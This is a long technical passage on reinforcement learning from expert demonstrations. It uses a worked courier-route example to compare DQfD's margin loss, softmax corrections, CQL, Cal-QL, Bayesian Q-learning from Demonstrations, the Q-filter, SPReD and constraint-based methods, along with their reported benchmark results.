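Both methods reverse the true order of the two routes. The program has as much evidence about the bridge as about the ring road, and the evidence favours the bridge, but the program will always take the ring road. This is copying in the sense used here, and it happens even at small weights, above 0.1 for the margin loss and above 0.2 for the softmax correction.

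At any weight above 0.5, the margin loss gives values of 1.50 and 0.70, because the loss is zero once the gap between them reaches 0.8. The softmax correction keeps widening the gap as its weight increases. At a weight of 1, it gives values of 1.37 and 0.83. It distorts the values less than the margin loss does at moderate weights, but more at weights above about 1.6.

Now suppose the expert was right, and the ring road is worth 1.2 and the bridge 1.0. The softmax correction gives 1.38 and 0.82, a gap of 0.56, compared with 0.24 when she was wrong. The margin loss gives 1.50 and 0.70 in both cases, so we can't tell from its final values whether the rewards contradicted her. The softmax values keep some of that evidence in the size of the gap.

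| Case | True values (ring road, bridge) | Margin loss | Softmax correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert wrong, data on both roads | 1.0, 1.2 | 1.50, 0.70 | 1.22, 0.98 |
| Expert right, data on both roads | 1.2, 1.0 | 1.50, 0.70 | 1.38, 0.82 |
| Expert wrong, demonstrations only | 1.0, 1.2 | 1.00, 0.20 | 1.00, falls without limit |

### The error one state earlier

The error at the junction also affects the value estimate for the drive leading to it. Suppose that drive earns nothing and γ is 0.99. If the expert is wrong, the TD target for the drive is 0.99 × 1.22, or about 1.21, under the softmax correction, and about 1.49 under the margin loss. But the program will take the ring road when it arrives, so it will collect only 0.99 × 1.0 = 0.99. Without any expert-action term, the target would be 1.19, and the program would take the bridge and earn that amount.

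If another drive from the depot is reliably worth 1.1, the program should choose it over the drive to the junction, which will bring 0.99. With either the margin or the softmax term, it chooses the junction. The expert's labels can therefore change the decision at the depot even if she never labelled an action there.

This is overestimation caused by the expert-action term, which by design raises the value of the action that the maximum then selects. In the overestimation that Van Hasselt and colleagues studied, the maximum selected actions whose values were too high by chance. Double DQN offers little protection here because it relies on its two networks having different errors, and the term shifts both networks' estimates in the same direction.

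### Demonstrations only

During pretraining, the data cover only the ring road, so the loss has no TD term for the bridge and the total becomes ½(Q_R − 1.0)² + 0.5 J.

If the bridge's estimate starts near the ring road's, the margin loss lowers it until it is 0.8 below. The loss then has no further effect, so the ring road's estimate returns to its true value of 1.00 and the bridge's settles at 0.20. If the bridge's estimate starts below 0.20, it doesn't change. The 0.20 comes from the chosen margin and gives no information about the bridge. The target one state earlier is now 0.99, which equals the return the program will collect.

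The softmax correction also brings the ring road's value to 1.00, but the bridge's value never settles. The correction keeps lowering it, and no data counteract this. The fall slows as the gap between the two values grows, because the bridge's softmax probability shrinks. If both values start at 1.0 and each update uses a step size of 0.1, a gap of 5 takes about 3,000 updates and a gap of 10 about 440,000. In practice, training ends with a finite value for the bridge that depends on how long the run lasted.

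The difference matters once the agent starts to act. The bridge is really worth 1.2, but a greedy agent will not try it while its estimated value is below the ring road's. Suppose the designer switches the expert-action term off, and the agent occasionally takes the bridge at random, again with a step size of 0.1. Starting from an estimate of 0.20, the bridge needs 16 tries to overtake the ring road. A gap of 5 would have left the estimate at −4, and the bridge would then need 31 tries. The preference for the expert's action can therefore persist after the term is removed, and it lasts longer after a long softmax pretraining.

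### A softmax inside the target

The softmax Bellman operator shares a formula with the softmax correction, but it changes the TD target instead of adding a term to the loss, and it uses no expert labels. In *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, Song, Parr and Carin (2019) replace the maximum in the target with an average of the next state's values, weighted by their softmax probabilities. For next-state values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the usual target uses 1.0. The softmax average is 0.84 when the inverse temperature τ, which corresponds to η, is 1, and 0.97 when τ is 10.

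Using a softmax-weighted average of the next state's action values changes the values of earlier states without raising any action at the next state above another. The average can never exceed the maximum, so it reduces overestimation, which Song and colleagues prove under the same assumptions that Van Hasselt and colleagues used. Repeating the ordinary Bellman update converges because each update brings any two different sets of values closer together. At some temperatures, the softmax update lacks this guarantee. Song and colleagues show that its values still stay within a bounded distance below the optimal ones, and that the bound shrinks as τ grows.

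They tested the operator in DQN on six Atari games. The average score rose from 197 to 8,868 in Asterix, where DQN is known to overestimate values, and from 4,090 to 8,067 in Seaquest. These are the best results from three values of τ, but in Double DQN, τ = 1 lowered the Seaquest score from 5,695 to 272.

A program could use both softmaxes, since they act in different places. In the example with the mistaken expert, a softmax target with τ = 1 would lower the inflated 1.21 to about 1.10 and the margin loss's 1.49 to about 1.24. Both lowered values would still be above the 0.99 that the program collects.

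### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the softmax loss from another direction. They wanted to learn from a fixed log without overestimating actions that the log lacks, and they had no experts particularly in mind. Their method, CQL, begins by penalising high Q-values under some distribution over actions. Because this would lower everything, it also rewards high values for the actions in the log. It then chooses the penalised distribution to be the one that puts the most weight on high values, less a cost for concentrating on a few actions. That distribution turns out to be the softmax, and the penalty becomes

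α [ log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) ]

averaged over the states s and actions a in the log. The bracket is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the recorded action, with η = 1. On a log of expert demonstrations, CQL's penalty is therefore the softmax loss with weight α, and the calculation for demonstrations only applies to it directly.

An expert-action term applies only to the expert's choices, while CQL applies the same correction to every recorded action, including a beginner's. CQL's correction therefore indicates that the log contains evidence about an action, not that the action was good, so the recorded rewards have to separate good actions from bad.

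Suppose the program is estimating the value of a policy π, and the penalty lowers values under π and raises them under the log's own action frequencies. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in every state in the log, the average learned Q-value under π is then no higher than the reward π would really bring. The basic proof covers values stored in a table and assumes that every action occurs in the log in each of those states. With a finite log, the bound holds with high probability if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, and a larger log allows a smaller α. If the Bellman updates are exact, any positive α is enough. In the full algorithm, the policy keeps changing as the values change, and the bound requires the policy to change slowly.

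The bound applies to the policy's average value, not to each action's value. Suppose the ring road and the bridge appear equally often in the log, their true values are 1.0 and 1.2, and CQL treats every appearance as a label. With the same weight of 0.5 as before, the estimates settle at 1.02 and 1.18. The ring road's estimate is slightly too high, but the order is correct, and a softmax policy with η = 1 has an estimated average value of 1.106, below its true average of 1.108.

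That result is very different from the 1.22 and 0.98 that the same loss produced earlier. There, the TD data covered both roads equally, while every label was "ring road". The theorem requires the labels and the data to have the same frequencies, and Kumar and colleagues show that the lower bound is not guaranteed otherwise. An agent that keeps its expert labels while filling the buffer with its own transitions breaks this condition. So CQL's guarantee does not apply to ADET or DQfD during play, even though ADET's loss has the same form.

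The demonstrations-only case fails a different condition because the bridge never occurs in the log. The bridge's estimated value drops without limit, so it is still a lower bound but too low to be useful.

The penalty greatly raised scores on logs from skilled simulated walking robots. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method without the penalty, scored between −1.9 and 0.7 on three such logs, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. CQL, which includes it, scored between 104.8 and 153.9. A behaviour clone did about as well as CQL on two of the three, so these results alone are little reason to learn values. Learning values helped much more on logs that mix expert and random behaviour, where CQL scored between 91.1 and 110.5 and the clone between 0.7 and 10.1. CQL could use the rewards to tell good actions from bad ones, while the clone copied both.

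### Why low values cause a drop

In the table example, CQL learned the correct value for the expert's action. A neural network often does not, because lowering the values of untested actions also lowers the tested action's value through the shared weights. The greedy policy may still be right, since it depends only on the order of the values. The low values cause problems once the agent begins to act and collects real rewards.

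Suppose that after pretraining the agent values the ring road at 2 and the bridge at 1, while their true values are 5 and 4.5. The agent tries the bridge and raises its estimate to about 4.5. This is well above its outdated estimate of 2 for the ring road, so it switches to the bridge, even though the bridge is worse. It will switch back only after it has also corrected its estimate for the ring road.

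Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) call this unlearning in *Cal-QL*. They observed it while training CQL on a simulated pick-and-place task with image inputs. The Q-values were far below the true returns at the end of pretraining and jumped when online learning began. Performance fell at the same time and recovered as the values moved to the right scale, so the agent used its new experience to relearn what it had already learned in pretraining.

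Their remedy is to set a floor. They call Q-values calibrated if, in every state in the log, the policy's average Q-value is at least the value of some reference policy, normally the one that produced the log. Cal-QL approximates this by replacing Q(s, a) in the part of CQL's penalty that lowers values with

max( Q(s, a), V(s) )

Here V(s) is the reference value, usually the reward the recorded trajectory collected from s onward. Once an action's value falls below V(s), the maximum no longer depends on it and the downward push stops. In the demonstrations-only example, V is 1.0, so if the bridge's value starts higher, it falls to 1.0 and stays there. The floor has a small drawback in this example, because the bridge keeps a substantial softmax probability. The upward push on the ring road therefore doesn't vanish, and with η = 1 the ring road's value settles at 1.22 instead of 1.00.

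Across 11 navigation and manipulation tasks, CQL's average score rose from 42 before online learning to 71 after it, and Cal-QL's rose from 44 to 90. The two methods differed most when turning a pen with a robotic hand, where CQL fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. The log for that task combined 25 human demonstrations with runs by a clone.

Nakamoto and colleagues also deliberately built a narrow log, using one scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. CQL's values were much too low, and its performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's performance did not drop. With a varied log, the two methods behaved almost identically because the values rarely reached Cal-QL's floor. The floor should help most with expert demonstrations, which are usually narrow.

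### What later work found about the drop

*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that Cal-QL can still unlearn its pretraining during online training, despite its calibration. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) points out that the floor can depend on a single trajectory's return, which may have been high by luck. Nakamoto and colleagues found that replacing recorded returns with a network's estimates made little difference, but they tested this only on simulated kitchen tasks.

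Low values may also be only part of the cause. *OGPO* (2026) describes the drop as pervasive and reports Q-values that swing above and below the true returns. The most direct test is in *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that lose access to the old log once they go online. Tuning the strength of Cal-QL's penalty reduced the early collapse on two maze tasks but not consistently elsewhere. *ANCHOR* then penalised the Q-network for moving away from its pretrained values, measured by the difference between the softmax probabilities of the old and new values. The values shifted more slowly, but performance still collapsed.

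Holding the policy close to the pretrained one worked better. Cho and colleagues apply this constraint strongly at first and gradually reduce it to zero, keeping only a small CQL penalty. This greatly reduced the collapse and gave the best average final success rate over six tasks. It helped less when the pretrained policy was poor, since there was little worth preserving. The method relies on old behaviour early and phases it out later, as ForgER does with demonstrations.

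Cho and colleagues also found that replaying the old log gave important protection against the drop, and that removing CQL's penalty online gave equal or better final results on all four tasks they tested. Nakamoto and colleagues, by contrast, had found that dropping the penalty while still training on the log lowered the average score from 42 to 29. The log may explain the disagreement, because Cho and colleagues had removed it in both conditions, and an unpenalised agent that still trains on old data can again overvalue actions those data lack.

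Whether to keep the log seems to depend on how good it is. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, predicted that an agent should preserve the better of the pretrained policy and the behaviour in the log. The prediction was correct in 45 of 63 settings, and the opposite was true in only three. In 23 settings the log was better than the policy trained on it, as can happen when the demonstrator is skilled and the learner is mediocre. Methods that kept replaying the log did best in 19 of those 23.

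The drop in performance can be short. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed 24 runs of a method that also learns a model of its environment. Half returned to their starting performance within 12,000 steps, and all did within 38,000. That is little time in a simulator, but on a real vehicle it could mean thousands of poor decisions. The paper suggests keeping the pretrained policy available as a fallback.

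Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, questioned whether pretrained values are worth protecting. On six robot manipulation tasks, they compared two agents with the same pretrained policy and expert log, one starting with Q-values pretrained on the log and the other with random Q-values. Pretraining the Q-values had little or no benefit and slowed learning on several tasks. They used ordinary TD updates, not CQL, so the results don't show whether pretraining conservative values helps. Their explanation is that Q-values learned from a log reflect the policy that produced it, while online learning needs the values of the better policy it is moving towards. The two sets of values ranked actions differently even when the pretrained policy succeeded almost every time.

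## A softmax correction that fades with experience: Bayesian Q-learning from Demonstrations

In the worked example, a permanent expert-action term kept the program on the ring road even when it had ample evidence that the bridge was better. Che and colleagues designed Bayesian Q-learning from Demonstrations (BQfD) to avoid this. BQfD multiplies the softmax correction by the agent's uncertainty about the value being corrected, so the expert's label should affect the estimate strongly where the agent has little experience and hardly at all once it has plenty. The neural-network version behaves this way, but the simpler tabular version, as printed, does not.

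### Two assumptions

BQfD treats the optimal Q-values as unknown and looks for the values that best explain the evidence from the expert's labels and the agent's rewards. This requires a model of how each kind of evidence arises.

Che and colleagues model the expert's labels with the softmax formula from the worked example, also called the Boltzmann distribution, where a higher η means a more reliable expert. Under this model, large mistakes are much rarer than small ones. With η = 10, the expert takes an action worth 0.1 less than the best one 37% as often as the best, and an action worth 0.5 less only 0.7% as often. In *Informed Posterior Sampling*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023) justify using the formula for people. Suppose a person adds a random error to each action's true value, then chooses the action with the highest result. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel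 distribution, the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

This describes an expert who occasionally slips, but not one who is misinformed. *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate parameter for each kind of error. Deliberateness, which plays the role of η, measures how consistently the expert picks the action she thinks is best. Knowledgeability measures how close her own estimates are to the true Q-values. The courier who hasn't noticed that the bridge has reopened has high deliberateness and low knowledgeability, so she makes the same mistake on every trip.

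BQfD has only η. If the ring road is worth 1.0 and the bridge 1.2, an expert with η = 10 takes the ring road on 12% of trips. Her chance of taking it ten times in a row is less than one in a billion. A program using this model will therefore treat ten such labels as near-proof that the ring road is better.

For the rewards, Che and colleagues write the Bellman equation for a single transition and add a noise term:

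Q∗(s, a) = r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′) + ν

The noise ν represents chance variation in a single transition, such as a day with unusually light traffic. Bayesian Q-learning from Demonstrations assumes that ν is Gaussian with mean zero and fixed variance λ. Real traffic delays may not be Gaussian, but the assumption makes the next step tractable.

### A filter that runs backwards

A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity by alternating between prediction and correction. A navigation system, for example, predicts a car's position from its speed and corrects the prediction with a satellite reading. The correction is larger when the prediction is less certain. Che and colleagues use a generalised version in which the reading can be a choice from a list, such as an expert's choice of action.

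The filter works through an episode from the last step to the first. At each step, it sets the value of an action to the reward plus the highest value at the next state, which is the usual TD target. It then computes the variance W of this estimate, by carrying the variance back from the next step and adding λ. The expert's label provides some information, so the filter reduces W. Finally it applies the correction:

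Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ηW(s, a) [ 1(a = a_E) − π(a) ]

The bracket is the softmax correction from before, and W now sets its strength.

A label reduces the variance more when the program was less certain whether the expert would choose the action. For a single action, the new variance is 1/(1/W + η²π(1 − π)), where W is the old variance and π is the probability the program gave the action. With W = 1 and η = 1, the variance falls to 0.80 if π is 50%, but only to 0.99 if π is 99%.

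In this filter, the variance starts at zero at the end of each episode and builds up towards its beginning, regardless of how many episodes the agent has played, so the expert's influence doesn't fade from one episode to the next. The filter also has to invert a matrix with a row for every combination of state and action, which is too slow for most tasks. Che and colleagues replace W with an approximation based on how often the agent has taken the action, and this approximation makes the expert's influence fade.

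### Counting visits

Let n be the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The tabular pseudocode uses a step size α and a correction weight w:

α = 1/(β + n)

w = (β² + 4n)/(β + n)²

β is a positive constant. The formula for w is exactly the variance of a running average. Suppose an estimate starts with a variance of 1, and each new observation has a noise variance of 4. One update with step size α changes the variance from W to (1 − α)²W + 4α². The variance multiplied by (β + n)² starts at β² and grows by 4 with each visit, which gives the formula for w. The 4 therefore stands for the noise variance λ. This derivation and the rest of the fading analysis are this reference's own calculations.

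After each visit, the program moves the value towards the TD target y by a fraction α and then adds ηw[1(a = a_E) − π(a)]. It updates only the action it has just taken. With β = 10, the quantities change as follows:

| Visits n | Step size α | Correction weight w | Ratio w/α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0413 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 | 4.1 |

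The correction weight does shrink towards zero. But the step size shrinks just as fast, so the TD updates that should undo the correction weaken along with it. For a fixed target y, the value of the expert's action stops moving when the two pulls are equal:

α(Q − y) = ηw(1 − p)

where p is the action's softmax probability. This gives Q = y + η(w/α)(1 − p). Since w/α tends to 4, the value settles at

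Q = y + 4η(1 − p)

The bias never disappears. Suppose the courier wrongly prefers the ring road, worth 1.0, to the bridge, worth 1.2. If the program keeps trying both roads and η = 1, its estimates settle at 1.80 for the ring road and 0.40 for the bridge. A permanent softmax correction gives the same result with a weight of 4, eight times the weight in the worked example. With two actions, the expert's choice keeps the higher estimate unless the alternative is worth at least 4η more.

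The reason is that the pseudocode applies the same label again on every visit, as if the courier had returned to the junction and chosen the ring road each time. In a consistent Bayesian calculation, a label from one trip would count once while the rewards kept accumulating. The bias after n visits would then be about 4η(1 − p)/n, which is less than 0.04η after 100 visits.

Hao and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that uses the labels once, to form its initial beliefs about the environment, and afterwards updates those beliefs only on the agent's own transitions. In each episode, it draws one possible environment from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. They prove that its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true environment, grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. If the expert is competent enough,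 the regret also shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows.

Exact updating of this kind takes too much computation in practice, so they also built an approximate version whose loss combines a value-learning term with an imitation term. The approximate version lost much less reward than an agent without demonstrations. It also did better than an agent that received the same demonstrations but had no model of how the expert chose her actions, so the model itself was useful. Tang and colleagues extended the approach to tasks that never end. Both proofs assume an expert who knows the true Q-values, so neither covers the misinformed courier.

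### The correction inside the target

For large problems, Che and colleagues use a neural network and put the demonstrations in its replay buffer. The network applies the correction only when it draws a demonstration. The recorded action is then always the expert's, so the label is always 1. The loss on such a transition is

[ y + ηw(1 − p) − Q(s, a_E) ]²

The printed formula lacks a closing bracket, and this version places it directly after the softmax probability. The other possible place is at the end, where w would also multiply Q(s, a_E). That reading makes little sense, because the loss would stop depending on the Q-value it is meant to train as w shrank.

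With the correction inside the target, the network fits Q to y + ηw(1 − p), and a smaller step size only slows its approach to that value. The bias is ηw(1 − p), so in this version the expert's influence fades as w goes to zero.

Suppose again that the courier is wrong, that η = 1 and β = 10, and that the network fits its targets exactly and has already learned that the bridge is worth 1.2. The correction initially raises the ring road from 1.0 to about 1.44, so the program follows the courier. The ring road stays ahead while w is above 0.4. After eight visits w is 0.41, and after nine it is 0.38, so the program then switches to the bridge. If the courier was right and the ring road is worth more, the correction fades in the same way and the program stays on the ring road. For this to work, BQfD needs enough rewards from both roads, but it does not have to judge the expert. A courier who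 avoids the bridge because of the school therefore also loses her influence after nine visits.

The network version also lacks the softmax correction's term that lowers the other actions. It only raises the expert's action, so unlike DQfD's margin loss it cannot keep the values of untested actions low during pretraining. The correction can raise the expert's action by at most ηw, so an untested action that the network overvalues by more than that still has the highest value. The raised value also enters the TD target for the preceding state, as in the worked example, but here the overestimation is temporary.

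Che and colleagues also multiply each demonstration's influence by the agent's softmax probability of taking the expert's action, raised to a power ζ. They intend this as a correction for the difference between the expert's policy and the agent's that takes little computation. It gives more weight to expert actions the agent would probably take anyway. With ζ = 0.5, an expert action that the agent gives a 1% probability gets a tenth of full weight. The expert actions the agent is least likely to take therefore take longest to have an effect.

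### A treasure or a bomb

Che and colleagues first tested BQfD on DeepSea, a simple environment that is hard to explore. In their test, the agent starts in the top left corner of a 50 × 50 grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Moving left gives no reward, and moving right gives a reward of −0.01/50. The bottom right corner holds either a treasure worth +1 or a bomb worth −1, and the agent must move right at every step to reach it. An agent that moves at random would reach that corner about once in 10¹⁵ episodes.

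Every agent received one expert trajectory, which always led to the bottom right corner. When that corner held a treasure, BQfD and DQfD both earned the best possible reward after a single training episode, without pretraining. DQN, which had the same trajectory in its replay buffer but no expert-action term, took much longer.

DQfD did very badly when there was a bomb in the corner. BQfD learned to avoid the bomb, though more slowly than it had learned to reach the treasure.

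The resting values of the margin loss explain DQfD's failure. Only the expert's last move is a real mistake, because until then the agent can still turn left with almost no loss of reward. At that last step, moving right is worth −1 and moving left is worth 0. With equal data on both moves and the same weights as in the worked example, the margin loss would bring both values to −0.5. But the agent mostly takes the action it values more, so it collects more data on that action. If only one transition in a hundred at that step is a left move, the values settle at −0.98 for right and −1.78 for left.

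The program then moves towards the bomb even though its estimate of the bomb's value is almost correct, because the margin keeps the safe move's value 0.8 lower. The error also spreads back to the start, one step at a time. In the state one step earlier, moving right leads to a state now worth −0.98, and the label is also "right", so the same values result. One mistaken label at the end of the route is therefore enough to make the greedy policy run into the bomb. The agent avoids it only in episodes where it randomly turns left, and those are too few to change the policy.

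In the network version of BQfD, no term keeps the left move's value low. Che and colleagues used η = 3 in DeepSea. If the left move's value is near 0, the agent prefers the bomb only while w is above 2/3. It has to hit the bomb repeatedly before w falls to 2/3, which may be why it learned more slowly.

The tabular pseudocode would have failed this test. It ranks the expert action highest unless the alternative is worth at least 4η more, which is 12 points here, and avoiding the bomb is worth only one point. It would also fail if the noise variance replaced the 4. Che and colleagues list that variance as 0.9 in one place and 0.6 in another, which gives thresholds of 2.7 and 1.8 points. They ran DeepSea with a network, so the result supports the version with the correction inside the target.

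### Six Atari games

The second test used six Atari games and one human trajectory of about 6,000 frames per game. The player knew the rules but occasionally made mistakes. For Freeway, where a game is short, the researchers repeated the same trajectory three times. They pretrained all three agents on this data and ran each three times. The DQN agent was the same kind of prioritised duelling double DQN that Hester and colleagues had used, with a different method of exploration. The table lists average scores over the last two million steps, with the standard deviations that Che and colleagues report:

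| Game | Human | DQN | DQfD | BQfD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 110 | 221 ± 75 | 291 ± 119 | 354 ± 132 |
| Chopper Command | 33,800 | 4,493 ± 1,295 | 7,067 ± 2,403 | 7,377 ± 2,801 |
| Freeway | 27 | 30.4 ± 0.4 | 28.2 ± 0.8 | 29.8 ± 0.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 30,000 | 3,628 ± 725 | 4,927 ± 993 | 3,550 ± 613 |
| Seaquest | 34,000 | 20,595 ± 8,248 | 22,388 ± 6,294 | 28,546 ± 11,613 |
| Video Pinball | 82,000 | 8,619 ± 12,582 | 17,235 ± 15,906 | 30,668 ± 18,772 |

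BQfD has the highest average in four games. In all four, its lead over DQfD is smaller than the standard deviation of either method, and three runs are too few to make such a lead convincing. The difference between the two methods exceeds both standard deviations only in Freeway, where BQfD is better, and in Ms. Pac-Man, where DQfD is better. Che and colleagues write that BQfD still beat DQN in Ms. Pac-Man, but in their own results it scored slightly lower.

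The tuning also favoured BQfD. The researchers used tests on Seaquest, one of the four games it won, to choose its learning rate, noise variance and the rate at which demonstrations lose priority. They tuned it again for Ms. Pac-Man. The two competitors kept the settings from their original papers.

BQfD beat the human score only in Breakout and Freeway, where DQN also beat it. The scores are therefore no evidence that a fading correction helps an agent surpass its demonstrator. In Video Pinball, DQN averaged 8,619 points, whereas the similar agent in Hester and colleagues' experiments reached 101,340 in its best stretch. These measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that none of the three agents came close to the best score deep Q-learning can reach in that game.

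Che and colleagues expected demonstrations to speed up early learning, but the three agents did not differ significantly at first. BQfD's advantage appeared late in training. A fading correction could produce that pattern, because DQfD's permanent margin would still distort the values after BQfD's correction had gone. But BQfD also replayed its demonstrations less and less often, on a schedule that ran to 120 million steps. ForgER showed that dropping demonstrations can help by itself, so the late advantage could come from the schedule.

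The visit counts were also unreliable. Training took 21 days per game, and time limits on the computers forced the researchers to stop and reload the agents. They did not save the replay buffer, and after each reload they replaced the individual visit counts with an average over the expert data. The correction weight therefore no longer matched the agent's experience of each state. Comparing against a DQfD agent with the same replay schedule would have shown whether the weight contributed anything beyond the schedule.

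### Copying only where the values agree

A fading correction releases the agent from good and bad labels alike. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, tried to separate them. They worked with simulated robot arms, whose actions are continuous, so they trained two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor outputs an action that the critic values highly. A cloning loss also pulls the actor towards the demonstrated action a_E, but only if the critic values that action more:

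‖π(s) − a_E‖² if Q(s, a_E) > Q(s, π(s)), and 0 otherwise

Here π(s) is the actor's action. Nair and colleagues call this condition the Q-filter. Once the critic gives the actor's action a higher value than the demonstrated one, the label for that state has no further effect. They say DQfD's margin loss, by contrast, can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. The label also stays out of the Q-values, because the cloning loss trains only the actor and adds no margin or bonus to any TD target.

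A person recorded 100 demonstrations per task in virtual reality. Only 7 of the 100 demonstrations of sliding a puck to a target succeeded. The baseline agent had no demonstrations and used hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the place the object reached as the goal. With demonstrations and the filter, the robot learned block pushing four times as fast as the baseline and puck sliding twice as fast. It also learned to stack three blocks, succeeding 99% of the time when only a complete stack earned a reward. A clone succeeded 1% of the time, and the baseline never did.

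Most of this benefit came from the cloning loss. Without it, the agent took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never learned to stack four. The filter made a smaller difference. Removing it slowed learning with three blocks but had mixed results on taller stacks. Those comparisons used two runs for four and five blocks and one run for six, so they are weak evidence.

Che and colleagues object that learned Q-values are often unreliable and change frequently, which makes them a poor basis for judging an expert. The objection is strongest at the start of training, when the critic's estimates are close to random. The errors also tend to favour the agent, because training moves the actor towards actions that the critic overvalues. As a result, the filter will reject some good labels.

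Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, tested a remedy. Their method, SPReD, trains ten critics and uses the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. One variant, SPReD-P, multiplies the cloning loss by the estimated probability that the expert's action is better:

Φ( (mean Q of expert's action − mean Q of agent's action) / √(sum of the two variances) )

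Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the expert's action is ahead by 0.2 on average. The weight is 0.61 if the critics' estimates for each action have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.998 if the standard deviation is 0.05. The Q-filter would apply the cloning loss at full strength in both cases. The other variant, SPReD-E, has a weight that rises with the expert action's lead relative to the spread of the estimates, and is zero if the expert's action is behind.

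Zhu and colleagues compared both variants with the Q-filter and with a version of the filter that uses the average of ten critics. The success rates below are averages of five runs, after one million steps for the first two tasks and ten million for stacking:

| Task | Q-filter | Q-filter, ten critics | SPReD-P | SPReD-E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a block | 79% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Pick and place | 61% | 69% | 83% | 89% |
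| Stack two blocks | 5% | 14% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack three blocks | 5% | 4% | 25% | 38% |

Averaging ten critics helped a little, and replacing the yes-or-no decision with a graded one helped much more, at least on these tasks. But the ten-critic filter did slightly better than SPReD-E at rotating a block in a robotic hand, 86% against 83%.

The stacking results support the objection to the Q-filter. The stacking demonstrations succeeded every time, so the filter had few bad labels to remove, and its low scores there more likely come from rejecting good labels. Zhu and colleagues also argue that graded weights always make the training signal less noisy, which cannot be true because a filter that rejects every label adds no noise.

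The best way to weight a label under great uncertainty remains unclear. As the critics' disagreement grows, SPReD-P's weight approaches one half and SPReD-E's approaches zero, whereas BQfD gives the label its greatest weight when the agent is most uncertain. Both SPReD variants did well on the stacking tasks, which suggests that the exact weight in uncertain states matters less than avoiding sudden switches between copying the expert's action and ignoring it.

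### A region around the expert

Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, limit how far the agent may depart from the expert instead of judging the expert's actions one by one. Their method trains a policy directly, without Q-learning, but it addresses the same problem. Many earlier methods add a term to the agent's objective that penalizes differing from the expert. DQfD's margin loss is a penalty of this general kind. Jing and colleagues show that if the expert is imperfect, such a penalty can change which policy is optimal, so that it is no longer the one that earns the most reward.

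They use a constraint instead. The agent maximises its reward, provided that the distance between its behaviour and the expert's is no more than a tolerance d. The distance compares how often the two visit each combination of state and action. While the agent stays within the tolerance, the demonstrations have no effect on its training. After each update, d grows by a small factor:

d ← d(1 + ε)

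At the courier's junction, the ring road is worth 1.0 and the bridge 1.2, and the courier always takes the ring road. The distance is the share of trips on which the program takes the bridge. A penalty of 0.3 times that distance outweighs the bridge's advantage of 0.2, so the program never takes the bridge. If a constraint instead limits the distance to a tolerance of 0.1, the program takes the bridge on 10% of trips, and that share rises to 100% as the tolerance grows. If ε is 0.002, the tolerance doubles about every 350 updates.

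Che and colleagues raised two objections. The first is that the method requires the expert's policy to be a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. This is inaccurate, because the definition used by Jing and colleagues also covers policies that are not local optima. The second is that an agent confined to a region around the expert cannot correct the expert's mistakes. This would be true of a small, fixed tolerance, but a growing one eventually lets the agent leave the region.

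Jing and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks with rare rewards, using one imperfect demonstration for each. The hardest was Ant, a four-legged robot with eight joints to control. The demonstration scored 1,942, and the agent with the constraint scored 2,646. An agent with a permanent penalty scored −3,711, and one whose penalty faded during training scored −117. Jing and colleagues point out that a fading penalty distorts the objective until it reaches zero, while the constraint stops affecting the agent as soon as it is satisfied.

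The starting tolerance still matters. On a simulated running robot, a large fixed tolerance made the demonstrations useless because the constraint almost never applied, and a very small one kept the agent too close to a mediocre expert. Letting a small tolerance grow gave better results overall than keeping it fixed, and minor changes to the growth rate made little difference.

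## Demonstrations without an expert-action term: NAC, R2D3 and RLPD

ForgER, BQfD and the growing tolerance all weaken the expert's influence as training goes on. A simpler option is to leave out the expert-action term and use Q-learning to learn from the rewards in the demonstrations. This approach did poorly in DQfD's own comparison, where two replay-only methods did far worse than DQfD on two Atari games. Several later methods work without the term, but each needs another safeguard against wrong values for untested actions.

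### One objective for both kinds of data

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* that an imitation loss and a reward objective are hard to optimise together, especially when the demonstrations are poor. The imitation loss pushes the agent to repeat the expert's mistakes, even when avoiding them would earn more reward. Their method, Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), uses the same loss for demonstrations and for the agent's own transitions. This loss depends on rewards and does not require the recorded actions to be good.

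NAC belongs to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A constant α sets the size of the bonus. The value of a state is then a softened maximum over its actions:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α)

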